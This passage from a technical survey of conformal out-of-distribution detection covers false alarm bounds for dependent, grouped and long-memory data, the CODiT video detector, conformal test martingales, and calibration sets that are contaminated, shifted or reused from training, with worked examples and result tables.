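If k is too large to leave room for a gap, the definition compares two unbroken stretches of n + 1 − τ scores, one ending with $S_{n+1}$ and the other with $S_k$. Write $\bar\Psi_\tau$ for the average over all k from 1 to n + 1. For a score function fixed in advance that looks at one observation at a time, Barber and Pananjady's theorem gives

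$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha + \min_\tau\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + \bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

In the proof, r is α(n + 1) rounded down, and the detector flags the new input if $S_{n+1}$ is among the r highest of the n + 1 scores. Deleting τ other scores can't push it out of the top r. Switching to the other shortened series replaces $S_{n+1}$ with $S_k$ and changes the probability of this event by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$. If $S_k is among the r highest scores in that series, it is among the r + τ highest after the τ deleted scores are put back. This holds for every k, so we can average over k. Without ties, exactly r + τ of the n + 1 scores are among the r + τ highest, whatever the dependence, so the average probability that $S_k$ is one of them is (r + τ)/(n + 1).

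For exchangeable data the switch coefficients are all zero and the bound reduces to α.

For other series it is easier to work with a standard measure of dependence, the β-mixing coefficient. It compares the actual series, with a gap of τ observations, to a version in which the part after the gap comes from an independent copy. If β(τ) is near zero, what happens after the gap is almost independent of what came before. For a stationary series, whose distribution doesn't change over time, Barber and Pananjady show that $\bar\Psi_\tau$ is at most 2β(τ). The excess false alarm rate is therefore at most

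$$\min_\tau\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

In a moving average of order 20, each value is the sum of the current random shock and the 20 before it. A gap of 20 removes all dependence, so β(20) = 0. With n = 1,000, the excess is at most 20/1,001, or about 2 percentage points. A nominal false alarm rate of 5% can thus rise to at most about 7%, and it can't fall below about 3% because a matching bound holds in the other direction.

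The excess allowed by the bound doesn't shrink with the threshold, so at a nominal 0.1% the false alarm rate could be as high as 2.1%, or 21 times the nominal rate. The theorem therefore gives a meaningful guarantee at a 5% threshold but very little at extreme percentiles.

How close do real series come to the bound? Barber and Pananjady prove that it can't be improved by more than a constant factor. For any b between 0 and 1, they construct a stationary series for which the bound on the excess is at most b and the false alarm rate is at least

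$$\alpha + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,b}{4},$$

provided the observations can take infinitely many values. With probability b/4 the scores in their series climb steadily, so that the newest is almost certainly the highest. Otherwise all scores are independent. With b = 0.02, a nominal 5% becomes about 5.5% and a nominal 0.1% becomes 0.6%. A series that occasionally runs away is not much like a moving average, so the construction doesn't show that a moving average gets this bad. In their simulations of moving averages, though, the excess did grow roughly in proportion to the order divided by n, as the bound suggests.

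An earlier result by Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gives $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ instead of τ/(n + 1), up to logarithmic factors. For the moving average, that is 14 percentage points instead of 2, even before constants and logarithms. Their argument estimates the whole distribution of scores, and that estimate is accurate only to order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Barber and Pananjady's argument uses only the fact that deleting a few scores barely changes a rank.

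Two common complications raise the limit only slightly. If each score also uses the L preceding observations, as when a detector scores overlapping windows of video, the first term becomes (τ + L)/(n − L + 1). With windows of 16 frames (L = 15) and the same moving average, the limit for a nominal 5% rises from 7% to about 8.5%. If the developer trains the score on an earlier part of the same series, the first calibration scores may depend on the training data. In the moving average example with single-frame scores and 1,000 calibration observations, this dependence raises the limit only to about 7.1%.

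The theorem covers the input that comes directly after the calibration data. In the simplified video, that frame usually has the same score as the last calibration frame, and the tie prevents an extreme p-value. At a threshold of 0.001, its false alarm rate is about 0.1%, as intended. Most frames that a deployed detector processes come later, and the rate for much later frames is 1.9%.

### Bounds without mixing

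*Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) gives bounds that hold for every later input and don't require mixing. Mixing is hard to verify, and some very simple series lack it. In one of the paper's examples, each value is half the sum of the previous value and a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1. When the value is written in binary, the newest flip is the first digit after the point and the older flips move one place to the right. The current value therefore contains the complete history, so later values depend on earlier ones however large the gap between them. The correlation between values still halves with each step.

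Their alternative, the functional dependence measure, treats the series as the output of a mechanism driven by independent random shocks. They replace one shock with a fresh copy and ask how likely this is to move the score k steps later across a threshold. Let $\theta_k$ be the square root of that probability, for the worst threshold, and Θ the sum of $\theta_k$ over all k. When n is large enough, the false alarm rate differs from α by at most

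$$\frac{2}{n} + 3\left(\frac{\Theta^2}{4n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This is a weak guarantee in practice. For the coin-flip series, the estimates of Zhai and colleagues add up to a Θ of at most 4.4. With this Θ, the theorem applies to a 5% threshold only when n exceeds roughly 310,000, and even then it allows an error of 7.5 percentage points. The bound improves to order $1/\sqrt{n}$ under an extra smoothness condition, but the coin-flip series doesn't satisfy that condition.

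The actual error is much smaller. In a simulation with the squares of such values, a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% gave actual rates of 11.2% with 32 calibration points and 9.8% with 4,096. Zhai and colleagues say that their bounds cover a wider class of series but don't improve on the known rate for series that mix quickly.

### Why false alarms come in bursts

Even when the average false alarm rate is right, a user can have long quiet periods followed by many false alarms at once. Suppose the detector for the simplified video has exactly the correct 5% threshold. It flags 5% of ID frames on average, but because all 20 frames in a run share one score, it flags either the whole run or none of it. A window of 1,000 frames contains about 50 runs. About 8% of windows have no false alarms, and about 4% have a false alarm rate of 12% or more. If the frames were independent, rates that far from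 5% would almost never occur.

Zhai and colleagues work out this spread for the realised rate, meaning the share of ID inputs that the detector actually flags in a test window. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the score at time t lies above the true threshold and 0 otherwise. If dependence fades quickly enough, the realised rate over m inputs, after calibration on the n inputs just before them, is approximately normal with mean α and standard deviation

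$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{h=-\infty}^{\infty} \operatorname{Cov}(A_0, A_h).$$

The 1/n comes from random variation in the calibration set, and the 1/m from random variation in the test window. For independent scores, only the term with h = 0 remains, so σ² is α(1 − α). For the simplified video, σ² is 20 times as large. With n = m = 1,000 and a 5% threshold, this raises the standard deviation from about 1 percentage point to about 4.4. A longer test window reduces only the 1/m part, so the standard deviation stays above about 3 points however large m becomes.

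A user can estimate σ by dividing the calibration series into B consecutive blocks of length ℓ and computing the share of scores above the threshold in each block. The variance of these shares, multiplied by ℓ, estimates σ². This works because the blocks are long enough to contain most of the dependence, so different blocks are nearly independent. Zhai and colleagues use blocks of length $n^{2/3}$, which gives ten blocks of 100 for n = 1,000.

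They tested this on two standard models of financial returns, in which calm and volatile periods alternate, with a nominal rate of 10%. With about 524,000 calibration points and as many test points, the realised rate varied 1.4 times as much as independence would imply in the first model and almost twice as much in the second. An auditor who assumed independence and tested at the 5% level whether the detector keeps its nominal rate would have wrongly rejected a sound detector 16% of the time in the first model and 32% in the second. With the block estimate, these figures were 5.5% and 5.6%. With only 512 points, the block estimate is noisy, and the auditor would have rejected 11% and 13% of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with a suitably scaled Student's t distribution reduced these rates to 4.8% and 6.2%.

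### Long memory

In series with long memory, which occur in financial and geophysical data, dependence fades so slowly that the covariances don't add up to a finite number. Zhai and colleagues study series in which the influence of a random shock after j steps shrinks like a negative power of j. They use the absolute value of the series as the score.

If the exponent (without its minus sign) is above 3/4, the realised rate is still approximately normal, and its spread shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Below 3/4, the distribution is not normal even for very large samples. The series then has swings as long as the whole test window, so there are too few to average out. A swing in either direction raises the absolute value, which makes the distribution lopsided. The spread also shrinks more slowly. With an exponent of 0.6, it is proportional to $n^{-0.2}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data.

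The results below are for a nominal rate of 10%, with about a million calibration points and a million test points. The normal approximation in the table already uses a standard error corrected for dependence. The table's last two columns show how often a nominal 5% test wrongly rejected a sound detector.

| Exponent | Actual width of the central 95% range, in percentage points | Width by normal approximation | Wrong rejections, normal approximation | Wrong rejections, block sampling |
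|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.6 | 9.75 | 2.92 | 43.8% | 5.7% |

With an exponent of 0.6, the realised false alarm rate lay between 6.0% and 15.7% in 95% of cases. For a million independent inputs, the range would be 9.9% to 10.1%.

Block sampling does not use the normal distribution. It takes many pairs of adjacent blocks within the calibration series, sets a threshold on the first block of each pair and measures the false alarm rate on the second. It then rescales the errors in that rate to the full length of the series, using an estimate of the exponent. The method needs a lot of data. With about 4,000 calibration points and an exponent of 0.6, it still rejected a sound detector 14% of the time.

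Zhai and colleagues also applied block sampling to forecasts of hourly electricity demand in New England. They used the hours of 2024 to set a threshold that about 10% of forecast errors should exceed, and in 2025 about 8.8% exceeded it. If the hours are assumed to be independent, this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), because the expected range is 9.1% to 10.9%. Block sampling gives a range of 6.5% to 15.6%, so 8.8% is consistent with the 10% target. Similarly, a year of hourly readings from one sensor can contain little evidence about a detector's false alarm rate.

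All these results assume a stationary series. A lasting change in the ID population is a different problem, and longer blocks don't solve it.

### Several inputs from each patient

Grouped data cause a similar problem, even without any order in time. Suppose a hospital calibrates on 50 patients with 20 scans each and, in the extreme case, all scans of one patient have the same score. A new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the chance of scoring above all the others is 1/51, or about 2%. A detector that pools the 1,000 scans gives a patient who does so a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.05, it flags new patients who rank in the top three, which is 5.9% of them.

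Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, distinguish predictions for a new patient from predictions for a patient already in the data. A detector can face either task. If a known patient has enough earlier scans, a detector can compare the new scan with those alone, and the comparison is valid if the new and earlier scans are exchangeable. This tests whether the scan is unusual for that patient, so a patient whose scans have always been odd will pass.

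For a new patient, Dunn and colleagues' simplest remedy is to draw one scan at random from each calibration patient. If the patients are independent draws from one population, the 50 selected scores and the new score are exchangeable, and the usual p-value is valid. Its smallest possible value is 1/51, which is appropriate because the hospital has seen only 50 people. The result depends on which scans are drawn, so Dunn and colleagues also repeat the draw many times and average the p-values. Because of the factor of two for averaged p-values, they could guarantee only that the error rate is at most 2α, although in practice it was close to α.

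Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, remove the factor of two. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution stays the same when whole groups trade places and when the members of a group do. With K calibration groups, where group k has $N_k$ scores $S_{k,i}$, their threshold corresponds to the p-value

$$p(s) = \frac{1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{N_k}\,\#\{i : S_{k,i} \ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

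Every patient counts equally, however many scans they have. A symmetry argument shows why this is valid. If we had all of the new patient's scans, we could give each of the K + 1 patients the same total weight, divided evenly among their scans. The new scan would then be a random draw from this weighted collection, so it would fall within the top 5% of the weight at most 5% of the time. Because the new patient's other scans are unknown, the formula counts them all as scoring at least as high as the new one, which can only raise the p-value.

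Lee and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with equal groups and a target that corresponds to 20% false alarms. The average rates, in percent, were:

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 | 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores without a correction | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| One score per group | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Hierarchical p-value | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| Separate thresholds within and between groups | 10.6 | 3.7 |

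The last method, also from Dunn and colleagues, splits the error allowance between two steps and leaves much of it unused. Drawing one score per group gives the right false alarm rate on average, but with 50 groups the rate varied almost twice as much between runs as the hierarchical method's. The hierarchical p-value is the better default, except perhaps with only about ten groups, when it is noticeably conservative.

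With any method, a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration patients, no matter how many scans each patient has. False alarms can also be concentrated in a few patients. If scans of the same patient score alike, a 5% false alarm rate may mean that the detector flags nearly every scan of one patient in twenty.

Testing several new patients with several scans each adds dependence within the test batch. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, study the related task of selecting promising candidates from new groups while limiting the false discovery rate. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against it. A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, but it requires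 large e-values. For example, to select 5 of 100 candidates with a limit of 10%, each of the five needs an e-value of at least 200. Lee and Ren build e-values either from random draws within groups or from all members at once. The random version usually selects more candidates, but its selections vary from run to run.

### CODiT on driving video

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) apply the rule of one score per group to video. Their detector scores windows of 16 consecutive frames because some shifts are invisible in a single frame. For example, if a camera gets stuck and repeats one image, each frame looks normal on its own.

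As in iDECODe, the score is the error of a network trained to recognise a transformation. The five possible transformations affect the order of the frames: double speed, shuffling, reversal, reversal of the second half only, or no change. For each new window, the detector draws 20 random transformations and computes a p-value for each. Each p-value has its own calibration set, which contains one random window from every calibration drive. Fisher's method then combines the 20 p-values.

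In the main experiment, Kaur and colleagues generated 33 drives in clear daylight with the driving simulator CARLA, using 20 for training and 13 for calibration. They tested on 27 further drives and on copies of these in which rain, fog, snow or darkness gradually set in. Three earlier detectors served as comparisons, two of which score single frames with an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), while the third tracks motion between frames. For three of the shifts, the AUROCs in percent were:

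| Shift | Autoencoder | Modified autoencoder | Motion between frames | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 99.7 |
| Snow | 53.2 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| Night | 50.9 | 95.6 | 75.1 | 98.9 |

At a false alarm rate of 5%, CODiT detected fog and snow in the first shifted window and darkness after 1.4 windows on average.

The guarantee on false alarms is less convincing than the detection results. Kaur and colleagues argue that the 20 p-values are independent, as Fisher's method assumes, because the detector draws the changes and calibration windows independently. But all 20 p-values are for the same new window, so they tend to be small together. If all 20 were identical, Fisher's method at the 5% level would flag any window in the top three of the 14 possible ranks, which is 21% of ID windows.

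A conformal p-value based on 13 drives can't be smaller than 1/14, about 7%, so the combined value gets below 5% only because one window counts as 20 separate pieces of evidence. In another experiment, on the walking patterns of people with neurodegenerative diseases, the calibration set came from five healthy people and the detector combined 100 p-values. If all 100 agreed, it would flag one healthy person in six at the 5% level.

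Kaur and colleagues also measured false alarms on real videos of cars, using 14 calibration drives and five p-values per window. The rate was well below the chosen threshold, which they attribute to the tiny calibration sets. When they instead used all overlapping windows from 34 drives, about 862 windows in total, the average rate came close to the threshold. Their theorem doesn't cover this version, because windows from the same drive are dependent. A safer design would add up the 20 errors before computing a single p-value, as iDECODe does, and use only one window per calibration drive. With a threshold of 0.05, this requires at least 19 calibration drives.

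### Testing a whole stream

A user may also want to know whether a stream as a whole has stopped behaving like exchangeable data. Checking a fixed test again after every input won't do, because sooner or later it will raise a false alarm. Conformal test martingales solve this by treating the test as a series of bets against the p-values. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives the general form. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and, before each p-value arrives, chooses a non-negative betting function $f_i$ whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1. The capital after t inputs is

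$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} f_i(p_i).$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, each factor has a mean of 1 whatever the earlier p-values were, so no betting strategy makes money on average. This makes the capital a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream.

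*WATCH* (2025), which uses such martingales to monitor deployed AI systems, describes the bet $f(p) = 1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Nine p-values of 0.05 would raise the capital from 1 to above 20. The bettor may adapt ε to the p-values seen so far but may not also use the raw data, because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes, no martingale defined with respect to the full data can gain evidence against exchangeability.

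Unlike an ordinary detector, this test must compute each p-value by ranking the new score among all scores so far, including those of earlier test inputs, with ties broken at random. This makes the p-values independent if the whole stream is exchangeable. With one fixed calibration set, the p-values would all depend on that set, and the test could eventually accumulate strong evidence of a shift just because the set was unrepresentative.

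*Testing randomness* (2019) describes the bet as against both uniformity and independence, which limits the test's use on video. In the simplified video, successive p-values are similar, so a bettor can win by predicting that the next one will resemble the last. The alarm would be correct, since the frames are not exchangeable, but it would not help someone trying to detect fog. Feeding the test one randomly chosen window per drive avoids this problem if the drives are exchangeable. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the source of the plain autoencoder detector in the CODiT comparison, instead applies a martingale to the images within a drive. The martingale's value is a useful detection score there, but Ville's inequality gives no limit on false alarms.

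These martingales can also be slow to detect a shift. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports that its martingales lose capital while the data are exchangeable. If the capital has fallen to 0.001 when the shift begins, the simple bet needs 27 p-values of 0.05 to reach 20, compared with nine if the shift had come at the start. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that the standard construction can take a long time to detect changes, and proposes an alternative.

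## Calibration data that are contaminated, outdated or reused from training

Even when successive inputs are independent, a calibration set can misrepresent the ID inputs a detector will receive. Unlabelled data often contain a few unnoticed outliers, which usually make the detector miss more OOD inputs. Reusing the detector's training examples for calibration tends to cause false alarms. A calibration set from an earlier period or another population can cause either error, depending on which way the scores have moved.

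### Outliers in the calibration set

Suppose a calibration set of 999 images contains ten unnoticed outliers, and all ten score higher than a new OOD image. The new image's p-value is then at least 11/1,000, or 0.011. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 can't flag this image, even if it scores higher than every ordinary image.

The same outliers usually reduce false alarms. Araz and Spannowsky explain this by comparing the contaminated calibration set with an imaginary clean one. If outliers tend to score higher than ID inputs, we can pair the scores in the two sets so that each contaminated score is at least as high as its clean counterpart. Contamination can then only raise the p-value, so the false alarm rate stays at or below the threshold.

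This argument requires an outlier to be at least as likely as an ID input to score x or more, for every value x. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is stricter than an AUROC above 0.5, which only requires the outlier to score higher in most pairs of an outlier and an ID input.

How many detections are lost? Suppose the calibration set contains k outliers of the same kind as the new OOD input, so that the k + 1 outliers are exchangeable. The detector flags the new input only if fewer than α(n + 1) calibration scores are at least as high. The new input must therefore rank among the top ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ of the k + 1 outliers, which gives

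$$P(\text{OOD input flagged}) \le \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{k+1}.$$

If 50 of the 999 calibration examples are outliers and the p-value threshold is 0.01, the detector can catch at most 10/51, or about 20%, of similar outliers. A better score doesn't raise this limit, because it ranks the outliers in the calibration set at the top too.

The table shows the effect for a large calibration set and a threshold of 0.01. ID scores follow a standard normal distribution, and outlier scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 1.5 for a weak detector and by 4 for a strong one.

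| Outliers in calibration set | Weak detector: false alarms | Weak detector: OOD detected | Strong detector: false alarms | Strong detector: OOD detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 20% | 1.0% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.82% | 18% | 0.15% | 85% |
| 5% | 0.40% | 12% | below 0.001% | 20% |

Araz and Spannowsky list three cases in which outliers in the calibration data can push the false alarm rate above the threshold. The outliers may have low scores, an adversary may choose them, or they may also enter the data used to train the score. Some detectors, for instance, may give blank images very low scores, which lowers the score cutoff.

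Low-scoring outliers do limited harm if the ID examples in the calibration set are still exchangeable with new ID inputs. An ID input can raise a false alarm only if its score ranks among the top ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ when compared with those ID examples alone. With 50 blank images among 999 examples and a threshold of 0.05, the false alarm rate is therefore at most 50/950, or 5.3%. An adversary who can see the scores can do more damage by replacing the 50 highest-scoring ID examples with blank images, which moves the threshold to what was the 100th highest score and doubles the false alarm rate to 10%.

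If the training data contain outliers, the detector may learn to treat similar inputs as ordinary. A clean, separate calibration set still gives valid p-values for that detector, but the detector will probably miss similar outliers.

### Removing outliers without removing ordinary examples

Deleting the highest calibration scores to remove contamination can raise the false alarm rate, because ordinary data have extreme scores too. Suppose all 999 examples are ID and a user deletes the top ten. At a threshold of 0.01, the detector then flags inputs that score above the ninth highest of the remaining 989, which was originally the 19th highest of 999. The false alarm rate rises to 1.9%, almost twice the intended 1%.

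A few labels are enough to solve this problem. Araz and Spannowsky note that a team with a labelling budget can recover lost detections by actively cleaning the calibration set. The detector selects the most suspicious calibration examples, and a person inspects as many as the budget allows. The team then deletes only the confirmed outliers and keeps the ordinary examples that looked suspicious.

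In the example with ten outliers at the top of the calibration set, inspecting the 20 highest-scoring images finds all ten. An OOD image that scores higher than the remaining 989 examples then gets a p-value of 1/990, about 0.001, and the detector flags it at the 0.01 threshold. Labelling the whole set would produce the same result but require inspecting about 50 times as many images.

Any outliers that remain have relatively low scores, so the dominance condition may fail for them. But the procedure never deletes an ID example, so the limit for low-scoring outliers still applies. If the original 999 examples included ten outliers, the false alarm rate at the 0.01 threshold is at most 10/990, or 1.01%, whichever outliers the inspection finds. This calculation assumes correct labels. Rejecting rare but ordinary images during the inspection has the same effect as trimming.

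### Testing data from other sources

Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, study a hospital that has few examples of its own and needs outside data to train a classifier. Other hospitals may use different machines, so some of their images may be OOD for the first hospital. The first hospital decides what share π of OOD images it will tolerate, requests a small sample from each source and tests whether that source's share exceeds π.

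The test first computes a conformal p-value for each of the m sampled images, using the hospital's own calibration set. As in Storey's correction, a shortage of large p-values points to OOD images. Let T be the number of p-values above a cutoff λ. The p-value for the whole source is

$$u = \sum_{k=0}^{m} \binom{m}{k}(1-\pi)^k \pi^{m-k}\, P(N_k \le T),$$

where k is the number of ID images in the sample and $N_k$ is how many of their p-values exceed λ. The binomial factor allows for the unknown number of ID images in a source at the tolerated limit. The distribution of $N_k$ follows from the joint distribution of conformal p-values, so it accounts for the shared calibration set. The formula ignores any large p-values from OOD images, which can only make the test more cautious. The result is valid in finite samples if the scores have no ties.

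In one experiment, the hospital had 100 retinal photographs and used 60 to train the score and 40 for calibration. It received 40 photographs from each of ten sources, which mixed images like the hospital's own with images from another collection in random proportions. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the test identified 81% of the sources that exceeded a tolerance of 10%, and 70% of those that exceeded a tolerance of 20%. For sources exactly at the tolerated limit, the false discovery rate was highest at a tolerance of zero, where it reached 10.6%. The slight excess may be due to Storey's correction, which the experiment added to the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure covered by Vejling and colleagues' proof.

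Choosing sources this way rather than at random improved the classifier's accuracy by just under one percentage point on the retinal images and by up to three points on handwritten digits, where the contaminated examples had wrong labels.

The guarantee limits the risk of wrongly excluding a good source. A contaminated source can still pass, because 40 images may be too few to reveal the contamination. A team that adds such a source to its calibration set may then miss OOD inputs.

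### When ordinary inputs change

Contamination mixes a few foreign examples into an otherwise suitable calibration set. In an outdated set, every example may have been ordinary when it was collected, but today's ordinary inputs score differently. For example, a software update to a scanner might raise every score by half a standard deviation without affecting the diagnosis. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 12.6%, and a nominal 0.1% becomes 0.48%. If the update lowers the scores instead, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs.

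False alarms can also rise when only the mix of inputs changes. Suppose 80% of a driving company's calibration frames come from daytime and 20% from night, and the threshold flags 2% of ordinary day frames and 17% of ordinary night frames. The overall false alarm rate is 5%. If day and night frames later become equally common, the rate rises to 9.5%, even though the frames are still ordinary.

Weighted conformal p-values correct for such a change by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble current ID inputs. The weight is a density ratio,

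$$w(x) = \frac{f_{\text{new}}(x)}{f_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ is the density of ID inputs in the calibration data and $f_{\text{new}}$ is their density now. With higher scores more anomalous, the p-value in Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge s\}}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^n w(X_i)}.$$

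If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why the p-value is valid, suppose we know the values of the n calibration inputs and one new ID input, all independent, but not which one is new. If input j is new, the joint density of the n + 1 inputs is the product of their old densities times $w(x_j)$. The probability that input j is new is therefore proportional to its weight. The p-value is the share of the total weight on inputs that score at least as high as the new one, so it is at most t with probability at most t.

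In the driving example, day frames have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night frames a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose that, of 1,000 calibration frames, 15 day frames and 34 night frames score higher than a new night frame. Its ordinary p-value is 50/1,001, just under 0.05, so the detector flags it. Its weighted p-value is 96.9/1,002.5, or 0.097.

When the change affects only the mix of known groups, the company can also calibrate day and night frames separately, without knowing the new proportions. Weights are more useful when the change involves continuous quantities, such as patient age. But they can't make up for missing data. If current ID inputs include images from a scanner that never appears in the calibration set, the density ratio is infinite for those images. Even a large finite weight can prevent detection, because the p-value is never smaller than the new input's own share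 of the total weight.

### What happens when the ratio is an estimate

Sometimes the team knows the ratio because it created the difference. Jin and Candès give the example of a bank that adds female customers to its reference set to balance the sexes, so the sampling rates determine the weights. If a bank's customers have changed for unknown reasons, it has to estimate the ratio, typically by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

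Estimating the ratio is risky in OOD detection because the new inputs may include the OOD inputs that the detector should find. A flexible classifier learns that these are more common than before and gives them large weights, which raises their p-values. The team can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which features may change harmlessly, such as time of day or patient age, and estimating the ratio from those features alone. The detector then looks for inputs that are unusual given those features. OOD inputs can still distort the weights if they are concentrated at certain times or ages.

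Jin and Candès bound the effect of estimation errors, provided the team estimates the weights on separate data. Let γ be the largest factor by which any estimated weight differs from the true one, in either direction. For a single ID input, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2\alpha}{1+(\gamma^2-1)\alpha}.$$

If every weight is correct to within a factor of 1.2, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate can rise to at most 7.0%. If some weights are wrong by a factor of two, the limit is 17.4%. The bound depends on the worst error over all possible inputs, which a team can't measure from a finite sample, so in practice it can't guarantee a false-alarm rate.

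Even when the weights are exact, weighted p-values for a batch need not have the positive dependence (PRDS) that justifies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This property is likely to fail when examples with high scores also have large weights, as the night frames do. Jin and Candès therefore devised Weighted Conformalized Selection, which computes a separate threshold for each test input from the other inputs' adjusted p-values. A final step removes some of the selected inputs to keep the false discovery rate below the limit in finite samples.

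The extra work made little practical difference in the experiments. In simulations with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with weighted p-values also kept the false discovery rate within the limit, and both methods detected nearly the same share of outliers. On records of a bank's marketing calls, at most five of about 3,700 decisions differed between the two methods.

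Errors in the weights matter more when a test combines several inputs. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) tests whether a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one with a desired property. Known molecules without the property serve as the reference, so the test is equivalent to looking for an outlier in the batch. The weight of a batch is the product of its molecules' weights. If each of ten weights is 20% too high, the product is about six times too high. Laghuvarapu and colleagues stress that their method depends on accurate density ratios and propose diagnostics for them.

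### Why training data cause false alarms

Bates and colleagues point out that fitting a detector does not reveal how its scores are distributed on new ID inputs. The scores of its training examples are a poor substitute, because fitting adapts the detector to those examples and makes them look more typical than new ID inputs.

Reusing training data for calibration distorts p-values most clearly when the score is the distance to the nearest training example. Every training example is at distance zero from itself, so any new input that isn't an exact copy of one scores higher than the whole calibration set. With 999 training examples, every such input gets a p-value of 0.001, even if it is in-distribution.

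The bias can also be large for smoother scores. Suppose a developer estimates the mean and covariance of 100 normally distributed features from 1,000 images, then computes the squared Mahalanobis distances of the same images. These distances average about 100, compared with about 111 for new ID images, because each training image shifted the estimated mean towards itself and increased the estimated variance in its own direction. A threshold set on the training distances for a 5% false-alarm rate therefore flags about 24% of new ID images. With 512 features, the same procedure flags practically all of them.

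If the network was trained on the calibration images, its features may fit them unusually well, even if the mean and covariance are computed from other images.

### Splitting the data or training several times

The simplest solution is to train on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest. This preserves the usual guarantee and requires training only one detector, but with little data both parts may be too small. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024) compares splitting with methods that use every example for both training and calibration.

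In the leave-one-out method, the developer trains n detectors, each on all examples but one. Write $s_{-i}$ for the score from the detector that did not train on example i. The p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_{-i}(X_i) \ge s_{-i}(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Each comparison uses a detector trained on neither the calibration example nor the new input. Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten detectors, each trained without a different tenth of the examples. A bootstrap version trains detectors on random samples drawn with replacement and scores each example with the detectors whose samples did not contain it.

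The standard rank argument doesn't apply to these methods, because the calibration scores come from different detectors. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore treat the p-values as approximations without a finite-sample proof. But the leave-one-out version has a weaker guarantee, which follows from the counting argument for comparisons that can form cycles. The argument compares each pair among the n + 1 ID inputs using a detector trained on all the other inputs. If the training method ignores the order of its data, this procedure treats all n + 1 inputs alike, and the false alarm rate stays below 2α.

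One variant scores new inputs with a single detector trained on all the data, so the developer doesn't have to keep the other detectors. It relies on stability, meaning that leaving out a few examples hardly changes the scores. Without it, even the 2α limit can fail.

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the methods on eight datasets with a false discovery limit of 10%. Splitting used half of the available ID examples for training and half for calibration, while the other methods used all of them for both. With an isolation forest and the version that keeps all detectors, the shares of outliers detected, in percent, were:

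| Dataset | Total examples | Split | Ten-fold | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC (breast tumours) | 223 | 2.7 | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 351 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 367 | 23.2 | 22.0 | 32.5 |
| Breast (breast tumours) | 683 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 57.4 |
| Musk (molecules) | 3,062 | 8.1 | 0.3 | not tested |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 54.4 | 58.2 | not tested |
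| Satellite | 6,435 | 39.4 | 38.9 | not tested |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 3.6 | 4.9 | not tested |

The largest gains came on small datasets. On WBC, splitting left at most 56 examples for calibration, so no p-value could be below about 0.018, which is often too large for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Using all the examples roughly halved the smallest possible p-value. On the larger datasets the differences were mostly small, and on Musk the ten-fold version did worse than splitting. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because the results varied a lot between random draws of the data.

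The average false discovery rate never exceeded 10.4% for the versions that keep all their detectors. The variant that needs fewer computing resources was less reliable. With a nearest-neighbour ensemble on Musk, its bootstrap version had a false discovery rate of 18.9%, almost twice the limit.

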